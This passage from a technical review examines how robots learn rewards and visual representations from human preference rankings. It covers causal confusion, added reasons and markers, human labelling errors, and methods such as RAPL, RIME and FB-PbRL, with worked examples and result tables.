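The Reacher arm folded up and spun because fast joints were weakly correlated with higher rewards in the training data, and it spun faster than anything in that data. In the feeding task, nearly every example approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to minimise the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, which ranks a spoon behind the person's head above one in the mouth. A test on held-out comparisons can't catch such errors, since those comparisons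 come from the same kinds of videos as the training data.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, from the reward network greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help on the feeding task, where the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was relevant.

Tien and colleagues also withheld all information about the food from the reward network, which is the closest their study comes to a visual representation that omits something relevant. Success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy without that information still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the failure came from withholding the information from the reward network.

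It is also not enough for a representation to contain the relevant information in some form. The itch-scratching reward failed even with more data, a larger network, and inputs that included everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. It improved drastically once the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just completed a scratch. This suggests that even if the grip can be worked out from an encoder's 32 numbers, a reward learned from them may still fail.

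### What RAPL's attention maps can prove

Direct reward prediction failed in the simulated robot arm tests, where its learned reward gave a high score to a video the user disliked. Tian and colleagues suspect causal confusion, meaning that the predictor relied on irrelevant parts of the scene. To investigate, they drew heat maps over camera images. With 150 queries, the direct predictor's map was bright on the robot arm and the background. With 300, it shifted slightly towards the objects but stayed bright on the arm. RAPL's map was bright on the objects, the point of contact and the goal area. These results are consistent with causal confusion.

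The maps are weaker evidence than they look. The appendix of the 2023 paper shows that what Tian and colleagues call attention maps are averages of the network's activity. The encoder normally averages its features over all positions in the image and then applies the trained layer. To make a map, the researchers apply that layer at each position separately and average its outputs into one brightness value. If a position raises one output by 3 and lowers another by 3, the changes cancel and the position appears to contribute nothing. At this depth in ResNet-18, each position also draws on most of the image, so a bright spot on the arm may partly reflect an object elsewhere.

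A region can also be bright on the map without affecting the ranking. If a patch of background adds the same amount to the predicted reward in every frame, it may appear bright, but its contribution cancels out when two videos of equal length are compared. The published figure has only two images for each condition.

A better test is to change the suspected part of the scene and measure how the reward changes. Tien and colleagues could do this because each of their inputs was named and could be removed. The RAPL papers come close to this test when they switch from the Franka arm to the Kuka. After the switch, correlation with the true reward fell by 18% for direct prediction and 20% for RAPL. If direct prediction depended mostly on the arm's appearance, its correlation should have fallen much more than RAPL's. The numbers are rough and the comparison wasn't designed to test this, but they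 don't support the explanation that the maps suggest. RAPL still performs better, but it remains unproven that this is because it attends to the right objects.

### Could tuning the last layer repair a fragile encoder?

RAPL starts from a pre-trained network and inherits its flaws. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined 14 such networks in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*. They kept each network frozen and, for each of ten simulated manipulation tasks, trained a small policy on top of it to imitate 25 demonstrations. They then changed the tabletop texture or the lighting while keeping the task the same.

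Success averaged 63.1% in familiar scenes but was much lower for some tasks in the altered scenes. This drop is inferred from the effect of the researchers' remedy, which as much as tripled success in the altered scenes. That is possible only where success had been 33% or less. They attribute the drop to the usual practice of summarising the whole image in one list of numbers. The list describes the tabletop as well as the object, and the policy comes to depend on both.

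Tsagkas and colleagues leave the network's features unchanged and change how they are combined. A small trainable layer compares a learned query with the features of each part of the image and gives more weight to the parts that match. This made little difference in familiar scenes (66.4%, up from 63.1%). Nearly all the gain came in altered scenes, so they conclude that the frozen features already contained the useful information and the policy had been using it badly. Making the policy network larger didn't have the same effect. Networks pre-trained by filling in hidden patches gained the most, while two networks trained to describe the image as a whole, including CLIP, didn't improve.

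They also found that the networks encode frames of a gripper moving down to an object almost identically to frames of it moving back up. The frames look almost the same, but the robot has to do opposite things. Giving the policy the elapsed time raised success at picking from a bin by 16.4 percentage points, from under 50%. RAPL's matching step ignores the order of frames, so it cannot use timing to tell the two movements apart.

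Preference tuning may not fix the sensitivity to lighting and texture, even when RAPL's trainable layer could. That layer comes after the network has averaged over the image. Suppose a new tablecloth changes the layer's 512 inputs by $\delta$. The representation then changes by $W^{\top}\delta$, where $W$ is the layer's weights. A layer with only 32 outputs ignores at least 480 independent directions of change, so some choice of $W$ would leave the representation unaffected by the tablecloth. But if every video in the queries shows the same table, $\delta$ never occurs in training, and the rankings provide no reason to choose that $W$, which is the same problem as in the red box example, with a background in place of a colour.

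Preference tuning could therefore help with variation that appears in the query videos and is unrelated to which video is better, but it can't be expected to help with variation that doesn't appear in them. Even when the videos do include different tablecloths, averaging has already mixed information about the table and the objects, so cancelling the tablecloth's effect may also remove something useful.

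A layer that selects parts of the image before the averaging looks more promising. Tsagkas and colleagues trained theirs on up to 4,375 frames per task, each labelled with the correct action, and no one has tested whether 150 rankings could replace those labelled frames. Some newer networks may need less correction. VOTP's frozen video network performed well under such changes, although Tsagkas and colleagues found video networks less useful than image networks for controlling a robot.

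### Asking for the reason

If comparisons can't separate size from colour, we can ask people why they prefer one option. Hwang and colleagues attach a short reason to a preference, such as "the cube is larger", and use it to restrict what the reward model may learn.

A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$. A trainable encoder turns the video into a vector $\phi$, and the reward is the inner product $\phi^{\top}\theta$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

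$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training makes the part along the reason account for the preference. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder.

For example, let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$, and suppose the encoder gives the large red box (1, 1) and the small blue one (0, 0). The large box scores 1.4 higher, with 0.8 coming from the reason and 0.6 from the remainder, which includes the effect of colour. The penalty is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and training reduces it by removing colour from the encoder's second number.

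Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks with two cubes, where the robot had to handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing. For the test, they swapped the colours. The table gives the share of new comparisons that each reward ordered correctly when given images.

| Feedback used in training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
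|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, each task alone | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Comparisons, four tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Four tasks, with reasons as an extra score | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| Four tasks, with the strict split | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a reward that scores 5% is tracking the colour almost perfectly. Much of the improvement came from training on tasks in which the colours disagreed, before anyone gave a reason, so more varied videos can partly substitute for an explanation.

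Images also made the confusion far worse. Training on each task alone gave 54% on picking and 87% on pulling when the reward received the simulator's state, but only 17% and 5% when it received images. Results on low-dimensional states, including those of Tien and colleagues, may therefore understate the problem for robots with cameras.

The user has to give one extra sentence per comparison, and perhaps not for every comparison. On the state-based picking task, accuracy with swapped colours was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons. But a program wrote all of these reasons, and they were always correct, whereas a person might give the first reason that comes to mind. The image results also measure accuracy on comparisons, and Tien and colleagues found that a policy can fail even when this accuracy is high. Hwang and colleagues did train policies in the state-based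 version, where policies trained on rewards learned with reasons succeeded more often.

### Pointing at what matters

*CIVIL* (2025) reports evidence from real people, though it starts from demonstrations rather than preferences. The user sticks small printed cubes onto the objects that matter before guiding the robot through a task, and names relevant objects aloud while demonstrating. Software finds the marked and named objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. One encoder learns from these masked images, with part of its output forced to match the markers' positions. A second network learns to produce the same output from ordinary images, so the trained robot doesn't need markers or speech.

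Ten students each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine using demonstrations, markers and speech, and another five to teach it by demonstration alone. The markers and speech took some time, so the students gave about 9 demonstrations instead of 11. The robot still succeeded in more than 77% of trials, compared with about 40% when taught by demonstration alone, and it failed to pick up the cup in 15% of trials instead of 48%.

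The researchers pooled the ten students' data, drew about seven minutes' worth for each method, and tested the results in nine scenes over three training runs, so these figures don't describe ten separately taught robots. Eight of the students had interacted with robots before.

Attaching the markers took under 15 seconds, but it is harder for the user to know what matters and leave nothing out. *CIVIL* acknowledges that people may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one. Forgetting is especially harmful because an object that nobody marks or mentions turns black in the training images. The user also still has to demonstrate the task, which preference learning was supposed to avoid.

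### Letting people name their own criteria

Freeform preferences, which ask for a separate winner on each criterion the rater names, come closest to solving the problem of changing priorities. In the chips example, the rater prefers B on squeezing and C on delay. Those two answers keep the features separate, whereas a single overall ranking combines them according to the rater's current priorities.

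Torne and colleagues tested the benefit of training on separate criteria in a simulated task where a robot puts a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations contained fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. After training, the robot placed nuts on the right peg faster than in any demonstration. The same policy did equally well when directed to the left peg without retraining. Policies trained on a single overall preference made only about 60% as many placements in the same time.

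Raters were free to choose their own criteria, and they came up with 41 different labels for the toast task. While teaching a robot to fold shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened and later, as the robot improved, whether there were wrinkles. Each judgement took about half as long as an ordinary comparison because raters could make several per viewing. But they made about five judgements per pair of videos, so each pair took roughly two and a half times as long. Raters must also be able to put their criteria into words, and somebody has to choose which labels the policy will use.

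Naming a criterion doesn't by itself prevent causal confusion. If the larger box is always red, a rater can pick a winner on "size" every time and the network can still learn to treat redness as size. Hwang and colleagues tested something similar when they used reasons only as an extra score. With images and just two tasks to learn from, accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose from 17% to 29%, while the strict split reached 71%. The freeform method may be less vulnerable because it starts from a large network that has already learned from images and text what "size" usually refers to. Torne and colleagues didn't run a test with swapped colours, so the extent of any protection is unknown.

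## What happens when people's answers are wrong, inconsistent or biased?

Suppose a user who wants intact chips watches two videos of a robot handling the bag, one where it grips the edge and one where it squeezes the middle, and chooses the squeeze. The user may have pressed the wrong button, been unable to see the robot's fingers behind the bag, or forgotten a squeeze that came early in the video. Or the user may have been in a hurry that day and chosen the squeezing arm because it was faster. Each of these causes produces the same entry in the data but has a different effect on what the robot learns.

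Pressing the wrong button is a fairly harmless error because it is random and unrelated to what the videos show. Errors on near-ties are also fairly harmless, because the Bradley-Terry model already assigns each answer a probability close to 50% when two videos have nearly the same value. Overlooking a detail is more serious, since the same user will probably overlook it in every video where it matters.

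A user's standards can also change between answers, so the answers can mislead the robot even though each is correct when the user gives it. In the earlier example, video B has a two-second detour and video C has one unit of squeezing. They are worth −2 and −3 to the user, who picks B 73% of the time. When the user is in a hurry and delay counts three times as much as squeezing, B is worth −6 and C −1, and the user almost never picks B. If the user gives half the answers in each mood, they pick B about 37% of the time overall. The robot then infers a mild preference for C, which the user didn't have in either mood.

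*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites realistic human error rates of 5% to 38% and a disagreement rate of about 25% between labellers, mostly from work on language models. If two people have the same preferences and each errs independently at a rate $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so 25% disagreement implies an error rate of about 15%. The error rate would be lower if some of the disagreement came from different preferences.

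### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

Most early tests of preference learning used a simulated user who never erred. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced this user with a set of scripted "teachers", each with one fault. All of them start from a weighted total of the true reward over a clip of $H$ frames,

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t ,$$

and prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)})$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta=0$ the answers are random, and as $\beta$ grows the teacher stops making errors. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 gives later frames more weight. Finally, the program reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$.

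| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the higher total | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ |
| Stoc | wavers, most of all on close calls | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | slips at random | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Myopic | attends mainly to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Equal | calls two clips equal if their totals are close | threshold on the difference |
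| Skip | declines to answer if both clips are poor | threshold on the better total |

Apart from the setting shown, every teacher matches the Oracle. The two thresholds rise as the robot improves, so a performance that passes early in training may count as poor later.

The Myopic teacher discounts early frames more heavily than its setting suggests. In a clip of 50 frames, the last ten carry about two thirds of the weight, and a squeeze at frame 10 counts 1.5% as much as one at frame 50. A user like this would teach the robot to end well even if it began roughly.

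Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot arm tasks. One was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The other, PEBBLE, has the robot explore varied behaviour before the first question, so early comparisons are more informative. Both learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Training on the assumption that 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, barely helped in a test with the Mistake teacher.

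The algorithms had trouble learning from Stoc even though this teacher errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so knowing the right model of human error doesn't keep the errors from hurting performance. The errors would average out with unlimited answers, but the algorithms had at most a few thousand on the walking tasks.

On the harder walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle. One likely reason is that the Oracle must pick a winner even when two options are nearly equal, and training then pushes their rewards apart. If so, a questionnaire should let people answer "about the same", but RAPL's published likelihood has no term for a tie.

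These teachers lack several of the faults described above. Their standards never shift, because the true reward is fixed, and they never miss a detail. Lee and colleagues also gave the algorithms the positions and speeds of the robot's body instead of images, to avoid the added difficulties of learning from images.

### Correct answers to a different question

All the teachers judge a clip by the reward collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but Knox and colleagues expect most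 people to prefer the second.

Their alternative measures a clip's regret, which is how much of the reward available at the start the robot has thrown away by the end. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward obtainable from situation $s$ onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

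The probability of choosing a clip keeps the Bradley-Terry form, with low regret taking the place of high reward.

In the chips example, suppose that once the fingers have closed around the middle of the bag, the arm's best option is to let go, which carries a penalty of 1. Clip 1 starts with the gripper open and ends with the fingers around the middle. Clip 2 starts from that position and shows the arm letting go.

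| | Reward during the clip | $V^*$ at start | $V^*$ at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Clip 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

People who judge by summed reward pick clip 1 with 73% probability, while people who judge by regret pick clip 2 with the same probability. An algorithm that assumes people judge by summed reward would treat most of the second group's answers as errors, even though those people correctly identified the arm that is acting sensibly.

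Knox and colleagues compared the regret and summed-reward accounts using 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The participants had first learned what each event was worth in dollars, so the true reward was known. On a score where 0 means perfect prediction and 0.69 means guessing, regret scored 0.57 and summed reward 0.62. Regret predicted the answers better, but neither account predicted individual answers well. The regret account also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which is doubtful when they know little about the task.

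*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that it may do little damage if people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action always scores 0 and the others score less, so a robot that maximises this score still behaves optimally. But if the estimate is inexact and some actions wrongly score above 0, the robot may gain more by going round in a loop than by finishing the task.

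The two accounts agree when both videos start from the same situation and run to the end of the task, provided actions have predictable results. Ranking complete attempts rather than clips of one or two seconds should therefore avoid much of the problem.

How researchers ask for preferences also affects the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) displayed either the total reward or the regret beside each clip, without telling people to use it. People's answers shifted towards whichever measure was displayed. Training people to judge by one measure also worked on the task used for training. In a new game, the training in total reward still had an effect but the training in regret did not, perhaps because the participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a clear effect in some settings.

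An answer that looks wrong may be partly due to the questionnaire. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people change their answers when they believe they are training a system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. For example, a user might reject a fast and harmless middle grip so that the robot doesn't learn to use it routinely.

### When do wrong answers change the outcome?

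Suppose a user would prefer one video with probability $p$, and something then reverses the answer with probability $e$. The video wins if the user preferred it and no reversal happened, or if the user preferred the other one and a reversal did happen. The total probability is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, the video wins 68% of the time instead of 80%. It still wins more often than it loses, so the algorithm gets the order right but underestimates the gap in value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75.

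The formula can also be written as $\tfrac12 + (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$, so reversals shrink every preference towards 50% by the same factor. As long as $e$ is below one half and the same for all pairs, the order of preference within each pair stays the same. But establishing that order takes more answers. For close pairs, the number needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is about 1.6 at 10% reversals, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

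The outcome is worse if errors concentrate on certain pairs. Suppose the grip is hard to see and something visible misleads the user, such as the middle grip looking firmer, so that $e = 0.6$ whenever two videos differ in grip. Without such a cue, a user who can't see the grip would guess, which gives $e = 0.5$. At $e = 0.6$, the user picks the better video only 44% of the time, and the algorithm learns that the user prefers the squeeze. More answers would only make it more confident of this.

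An average error rate can't distinguish these cases. If one pair in six depends on the grip, with $e = 0.6$ for those pairs and no errors elsewhere, 10% of all answers are wrong. If the same 10% were spread evenly across all pairs, every preference would still be in the right order.

### Rankings that no reward can fit

A person comparing videos of a robot can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For example, they might choose the gentler grip when the delays differ by less than two seconds, but the faster video when the difference is larger. Suppose A has a delay of 3 seconds and a grip force of 1, B has a delay of 1.5 seconds and a force of 2, and C has no delay and a force of 3. They would prefer A to B and B to C because of the grip, and C to A because of the delay. Rajaram and colleagues cite psychology research going back to 1954 that casts doubt on the assumption that people avoid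 such cycles.

No reward function can reproduce a cycle of preferences, because video A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. An algorithm that predicts rewards directly from these comparisons can do no better than give all three videos the same reward and treat each answer as a coin toss. The engineer can at least see from the poor fit that something is wrong.

RAPL can lose this warning. Add a terrible fourth video, D, and suppose the user gives three rankings: A, B, D; then B, C, D; then C, A, D. They contain the same cycle. But RAPL turns each ranking into a condition on distances from its first video:

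$$d(A,B) < d(A,D), \qquad d(B,C) < d(B,D), \qquad d(C,A) < d(C,D).$$

All three conditions hold if D is far from the others. If A, B and C are 1 apart and D is 5 away from each, the model gives every ranking a probability of 98%. The fit looks excellent, so a researcher can't tell from it that the user contradicted themselves.

RAPL is also insensitive to some plain mistakes. Suppose the encoder has placed three videos along a line according to their true values of 3, 2 and 0. A user who reverses the whole ranking still correctly implies that the video worth 2 is closer than the video worth 3 to the video worth 0. A user who swaps only the best two correctly implies that the video worth 2 is closer to the one worth 3 than to the one worth 0. For any three values, as long as the gaps between them differ, exactly two of the five wrong orders agree with the true distances.

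RAPL is partly protected against reversed rankings. If a user misread the instructions and ranked everything from worst to best, a model that predicts reward directly would learn the opposite of the true reward, but RAPL's distances would stay the same. RAPL learns which end of the ranking is good from the preferred demonstrations. However, if those demonstrations are the same user's top-ranked videos, the robot will imitate the worst behaviour in the set.

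### Errors that depend on what the videos show

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when errors concentrate on certain pairs. Their teacher follows the reversal formula above, except that $e$ is now a function of the two clips. They compared uniform errors, which are equally likely on every pair, with several other kinds:

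- Similarity errors are more likely when two clips are alike. One version compares the recorded states and actions directly, and another first compresses each clip with a neural network.
- Magnitude errors depend on how much the clips differ in the force at the robot's joints (or, for robot arms, in how far the gripper moves), on the theory that violent motion looks unstable and is hard to judge.
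- Margin errors fall on the pairs to which the robot's current learned reward gives the most similar scores.
- Hybrid errors combine the margin rule with similarity or magnitude.

They also built an adversarial version as a stress test, not as a model of people. It uses the true reward to find the wrong answers that best fit the robot's current beliefs.

Li and colleagues mainly tested *RIME* (2024), a method that looks for wrong answers by checking them against the robot's own predictions. They compared it with PEBBLE and two other methods, SURF and RUNE, none of which tries to detect wrong answers. A scripted teacher judged clips from three simulated walking robots and three robot arm tasks, with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers reversed. The number of comparisons allowed ranged from 1,000 on the easier walking tasks to 80,000 on a hammering task.

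On the walking tasks, RIME scored lower with structured errors than with uniform ones in 83% of comparisons at a 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. These figures include the adversarial version. On the arm tasks, RIME scored lower with every kind of structured error than with uniform errors at the 10% rate.

RIME and PEBBLE differ most clearly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each cell of the table gives RIME's average final score, followed by PEBBLE's.

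| Kind of error | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 652 / 635 | 555 / 584 | 473 / 466 | 309 / 234 |
| Similarity (direct) | 585 / 435 | 568 / 539 | 381 / 399 | 270 / 231 |
| Magnitude | 642 / 600 | 594 / 534 | 440 / 307 | 114 / 135 |
| Margin | 550 / 673 | 455 / 488 | 182 / 322 | 2 / 188 |
| Similarity and margin | 562 / 672 | 508 / 634 | 295 / 514 | 0 / 280 |

With margin errors, alone or combined with similarity, RIME did worse than PEBBLE at every error rate, and at 40% it learned nothing. This is probably because a wrong answer about a pair that the robot's predictions rate nearly equal hardly conflicts with those predictions, so it is hard to detect. Direct similarity errors did less harm at high rates. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips usually have similar rewards, so confusing them does little damage.

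The hammering task shows a similar reversal. RIME outscored PEBBLE 4,058 to 2,478 with 10% uniform errors, but trailed it 1,378 to 2,002 with 10% similarity errors.

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without error detection can beat RIME in most settings. Their final scores support this for HalfCheetah but not for the other two walking robots. With uniform and adversarial errors excluded, RIME had the best score of the four methods in only 4 of 28 settings on HalfCheetah, but in 15 on Walker and 20 on Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first in about 7. RIME does worse by the paper's own count, falling short of the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

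The averages are also uncertain because each comes from five training runs, and the runs often differed by more than the methods did. The researchers tried several mixtures of magnitude and margin errors for each robot and error rate and reported the most damaging, which makes this hybrid look worse than a mixture fixed in advance would. The safest conclusion is that a method that copes with uniform errors won't necessarily cope with structured ones.

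### A language model as the teacher

No people took part in the study, so the error patterns are guesses about the mistakes people make. As a partial check, Li and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that processes images and text, compare pairs of images. In one task a cart had to balance a pole, and in the other a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers, pole | Wrong answers, ball |
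|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| 32 | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| 72 | 0.8% | 29.6% |

Many of the errors came from pairs of nearly identical images, such as a pole leaning slightly left in one and slightly right in the other. Others came from missed details. In one case, the ball was already in the goal, but the model treated it as out of view.

On the pole task, almost half of the smallest model's answers were wrong, but the robot still learned to balance the pole reasonably well, scoring −201 (0 would be ideal). With the same share of uniform errors, the robot failed completely, scoring −2,237. In contrast, the two larger models' errors did somewhat more harm than the same number of uniform ones. The robot didn't learn the ball task from any of the models' answers. The larger models had only one training run each, so the comparison between sizes is weak.

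These results support the idea that errors depend on what the images show, at least for language models. They also show that the type of error can matter more than the number of errors. Confusing two nearly upright poles matters little because the two states are almost equally good, but failing to see that a ball is in the goal means misjudging whether the task succeeded.

### How far this applies to visual representations

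The experiments on structured errors differ from image-based alignment. In the main tests, the learned reward used the simulator's low-dimensional state rather than images, so there was no visual encoder for the errors to distort. The robots had to run, walk or complete simple arm tasks, and the true reward included no preference about how to hold something fragile. Unlike RAPL, the methods also learned rewards directly from pairs of clips. Nobody has tested these kinds of error on RAPL, so it is unknown whether its insensitivity to some wrong rankings would protect it from them.

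The amount of feedback differs too. The study used at least 1,000 comparisons, while RAPL's simulated experiments used 150 triplets. A real user might give only 20 rankings, so one wrong ranking would be 5% of the data. If each ranking has a 10% chance of being wrong, a user has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right and a 13% chance of getting four or more wrong. Two equally careful people could therefore give the robot data of very different quality.

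## Should noisy answers shape the representation at all?

RAPL uses all of a user's rankings to train the encoder, so any wrong rankings alter the representation itself and affect every reward later built on it. The alternative is to learn the representation from unlabelled recordings of robot behaviour, keep it fixed, and use the person's answers only to fit a small reward on top.

The argument for RAPL's design is that no general-purpose training task is sure to preserve what a particular user cares about. In the simulated grouping task, encoders that hadn't learned from preferences nearly always failed, even with RAPL's matching formula. One argument for a fixed encoder is that a wrong answer can distort fewer weights, since a small reward may have a few hundred while RAPL's trainable layer has about 16,000. An engineer can also discard a bad reward and fit a new one without changing the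 encoder.

If a fixed encoder leaves out how the robot grips the bag of chips, the robot can't learn the right grip from any number of answers, and the grip may be left to chance. An encoder trained on preferences can learn to distinguish gripping the edge from squeezing the bag, but if something regularly misleads the user into choosing the squeeze, the same training can teach the robot to squeeze.

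### Learning the representation without labels

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests both a fixed encoder and one that the labels can change. Its method, FB-PbRL, starts from five million recorded steps of a simulated robot exploring without a task. One network turns each situation $s$ into a code $B(s)$. Another network, $F$, learns to predict where the robot will go. The product $F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')$ estimates how often the robot will visit situation $s'$, with later visits given less weight, if it takes action $a$ now and then follows the behaviour that the vector $z$ represents.

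Multiplying the visits to each situation by its reward gives the expected total reward. If $z$ is the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over the recordings, this total comes out as $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. Teaching the robot a task therefore comes down to finding $z$, which typically has a few hundred numbers. With comparisons in place of rewards, FB-PbRL averages the codes over the frames of the preferred clip, giving $b_+$, and of the rejected clip, giving $b_-$. It then looks for the $z$ that makes the recorded answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry model:

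$$P = \frac{e^{z^{\top}b_+}}{e^{z^{\top}b_+}+e^{z^{\top}b_-}}.$$

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Up to constant factors, it is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\lambda}\;+\;\epsilon,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the length of $z$, $\delta$ the probability that the limit fails, and $\lambda$ any positive constant. The number $\lambda_{\min}$ is larger when the compared clips differ in more of the ways the code can represent. More comparisons shrink the square root, but they do nothing about $\epsilon$, the shortfall of the pretrained networks. The proof also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $B(s)$. This is exactly what a critic of fixed encoders doubts, and if the code omits the grip, the result doesn't apply.

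The experiments tested the two versions on 16 simulated tasks, with 2,000 comparisons each from a scripted teacher that made no errors. The table gives the average score, out of 1,000, over the four tasks in each group. OPRL is an earlier method that learns a reward directly and chooses its own queries.

| Tasks | OPRL | Fixed encoder | Encoder adapted to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner (Cheetah) | 276 | 424 | 622 |
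| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Moving a point through a maze | 337 | 69 | 571 |

Adapting the encoder helped on 15 of the 16 tasks. Part of the gain comes from the extra training on the task that the adapted version gives the other networks. Another variant continued training under a separately learned reward, so the labels affected the encoder only indirectly. It scored 537, 601 and 714 on the three groups of walking and running tasks. On Walker and Quadruped, most of the improvement appeared only when the labels affected the encoder directly.

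It is unclear from the maze experiment whether the fixed encoder discarded information about the goal. Yang and colleagues report that it did not, because a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs reproduces the true maze reward almost perfectly. But the recordings contain very few moments when the point is at a goal, so predicting a reward of zero everywhere would also give a tiny error.

The adapted version is a compromise between the two designs. While the labels reshape the encoder, FB-PbRL keeps training it to predict where the robot will go and penalises redundancy among the numbers in its code. RAPL's training does neither, so its encoder can shrink towards a single number, the user's current reward. However, cutting the weight on the labels to a tenth of its usual value made Quadruped walking worse.

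Yang and colleagues then corrupted some of the labels. On Quadruped, performance fell gradually, and at 20% noise FB-PbRL still beat the other preference methods. On Walker, performance held steady until a noticeable drop at 20%. These noise levels are milder than they sound, because the procedure turned some of the affected answers into ties instead of reversing them. If it chose evenly between the two, 20% noise reversed only about 10% of the clear preferences. The tests used the full method, with adaptation, so we can't tell from them whether a fixed encoder would have lost less.

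### Screening out suspect answers

Another defence is to train a large network on the answers but identify the wrong ones first. *RIME* does this for a reward network, which has no separate encoder. It relies on an earlier finding that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so an answer that conflicts sharply with the network's predictions is suspect.

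The measure of conflict is the loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the recorded answer. Suppose the largest loss among the answers that RIME trusted in the last round was $\rho = 0.2$, so the network gave each of them a probability of at least 82%. If someone had recorded one of these answers the wrong way round, the network would have given it at most 18%, for a loss of at least 1.71. In general, the loss of a reversed answer is at least

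$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

RIME trains on answers as given if their loss is below roughly this value. It adds some slack because the robot's behaviour keeps changing, and unfamiliar clips can raise the loss on a correct answer. The slack starts large and shrinks during training. If the network gives an answer a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the answer before training on it. It leaves out answers in between, and repeats the check at every update.

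The derivation assumes that the network is confident about every correct answer. When two clips are nearly equal, right and wrong answers both have a loss of about 0.69, which probably explains RIME's trouble with margin errors.

An untrained reward network can't screen answers, so RIME gives it a warm start. Before any questions are asked, the robot explores and gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the reward network learns to predict that reward. With 30% of answers reversed, the walking robot scored 431 without either defence, 483 with the warm start alone, 457 with screening alone and 741 with both.

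RIME still performs much worse when there are more errors. The table shows its performance with a fixed number of comparisons for each task and errors spread evenly.

| Task (comparisons) | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, score (500) | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, score (2,000) | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Pressing a button, success (10,000) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
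| Hammering, success (20,000) | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |

Doubling the comparisons at 30% errors raised success at pressing the button to 80.0%, against 22.0% for the same algorithm without RIME's defences.

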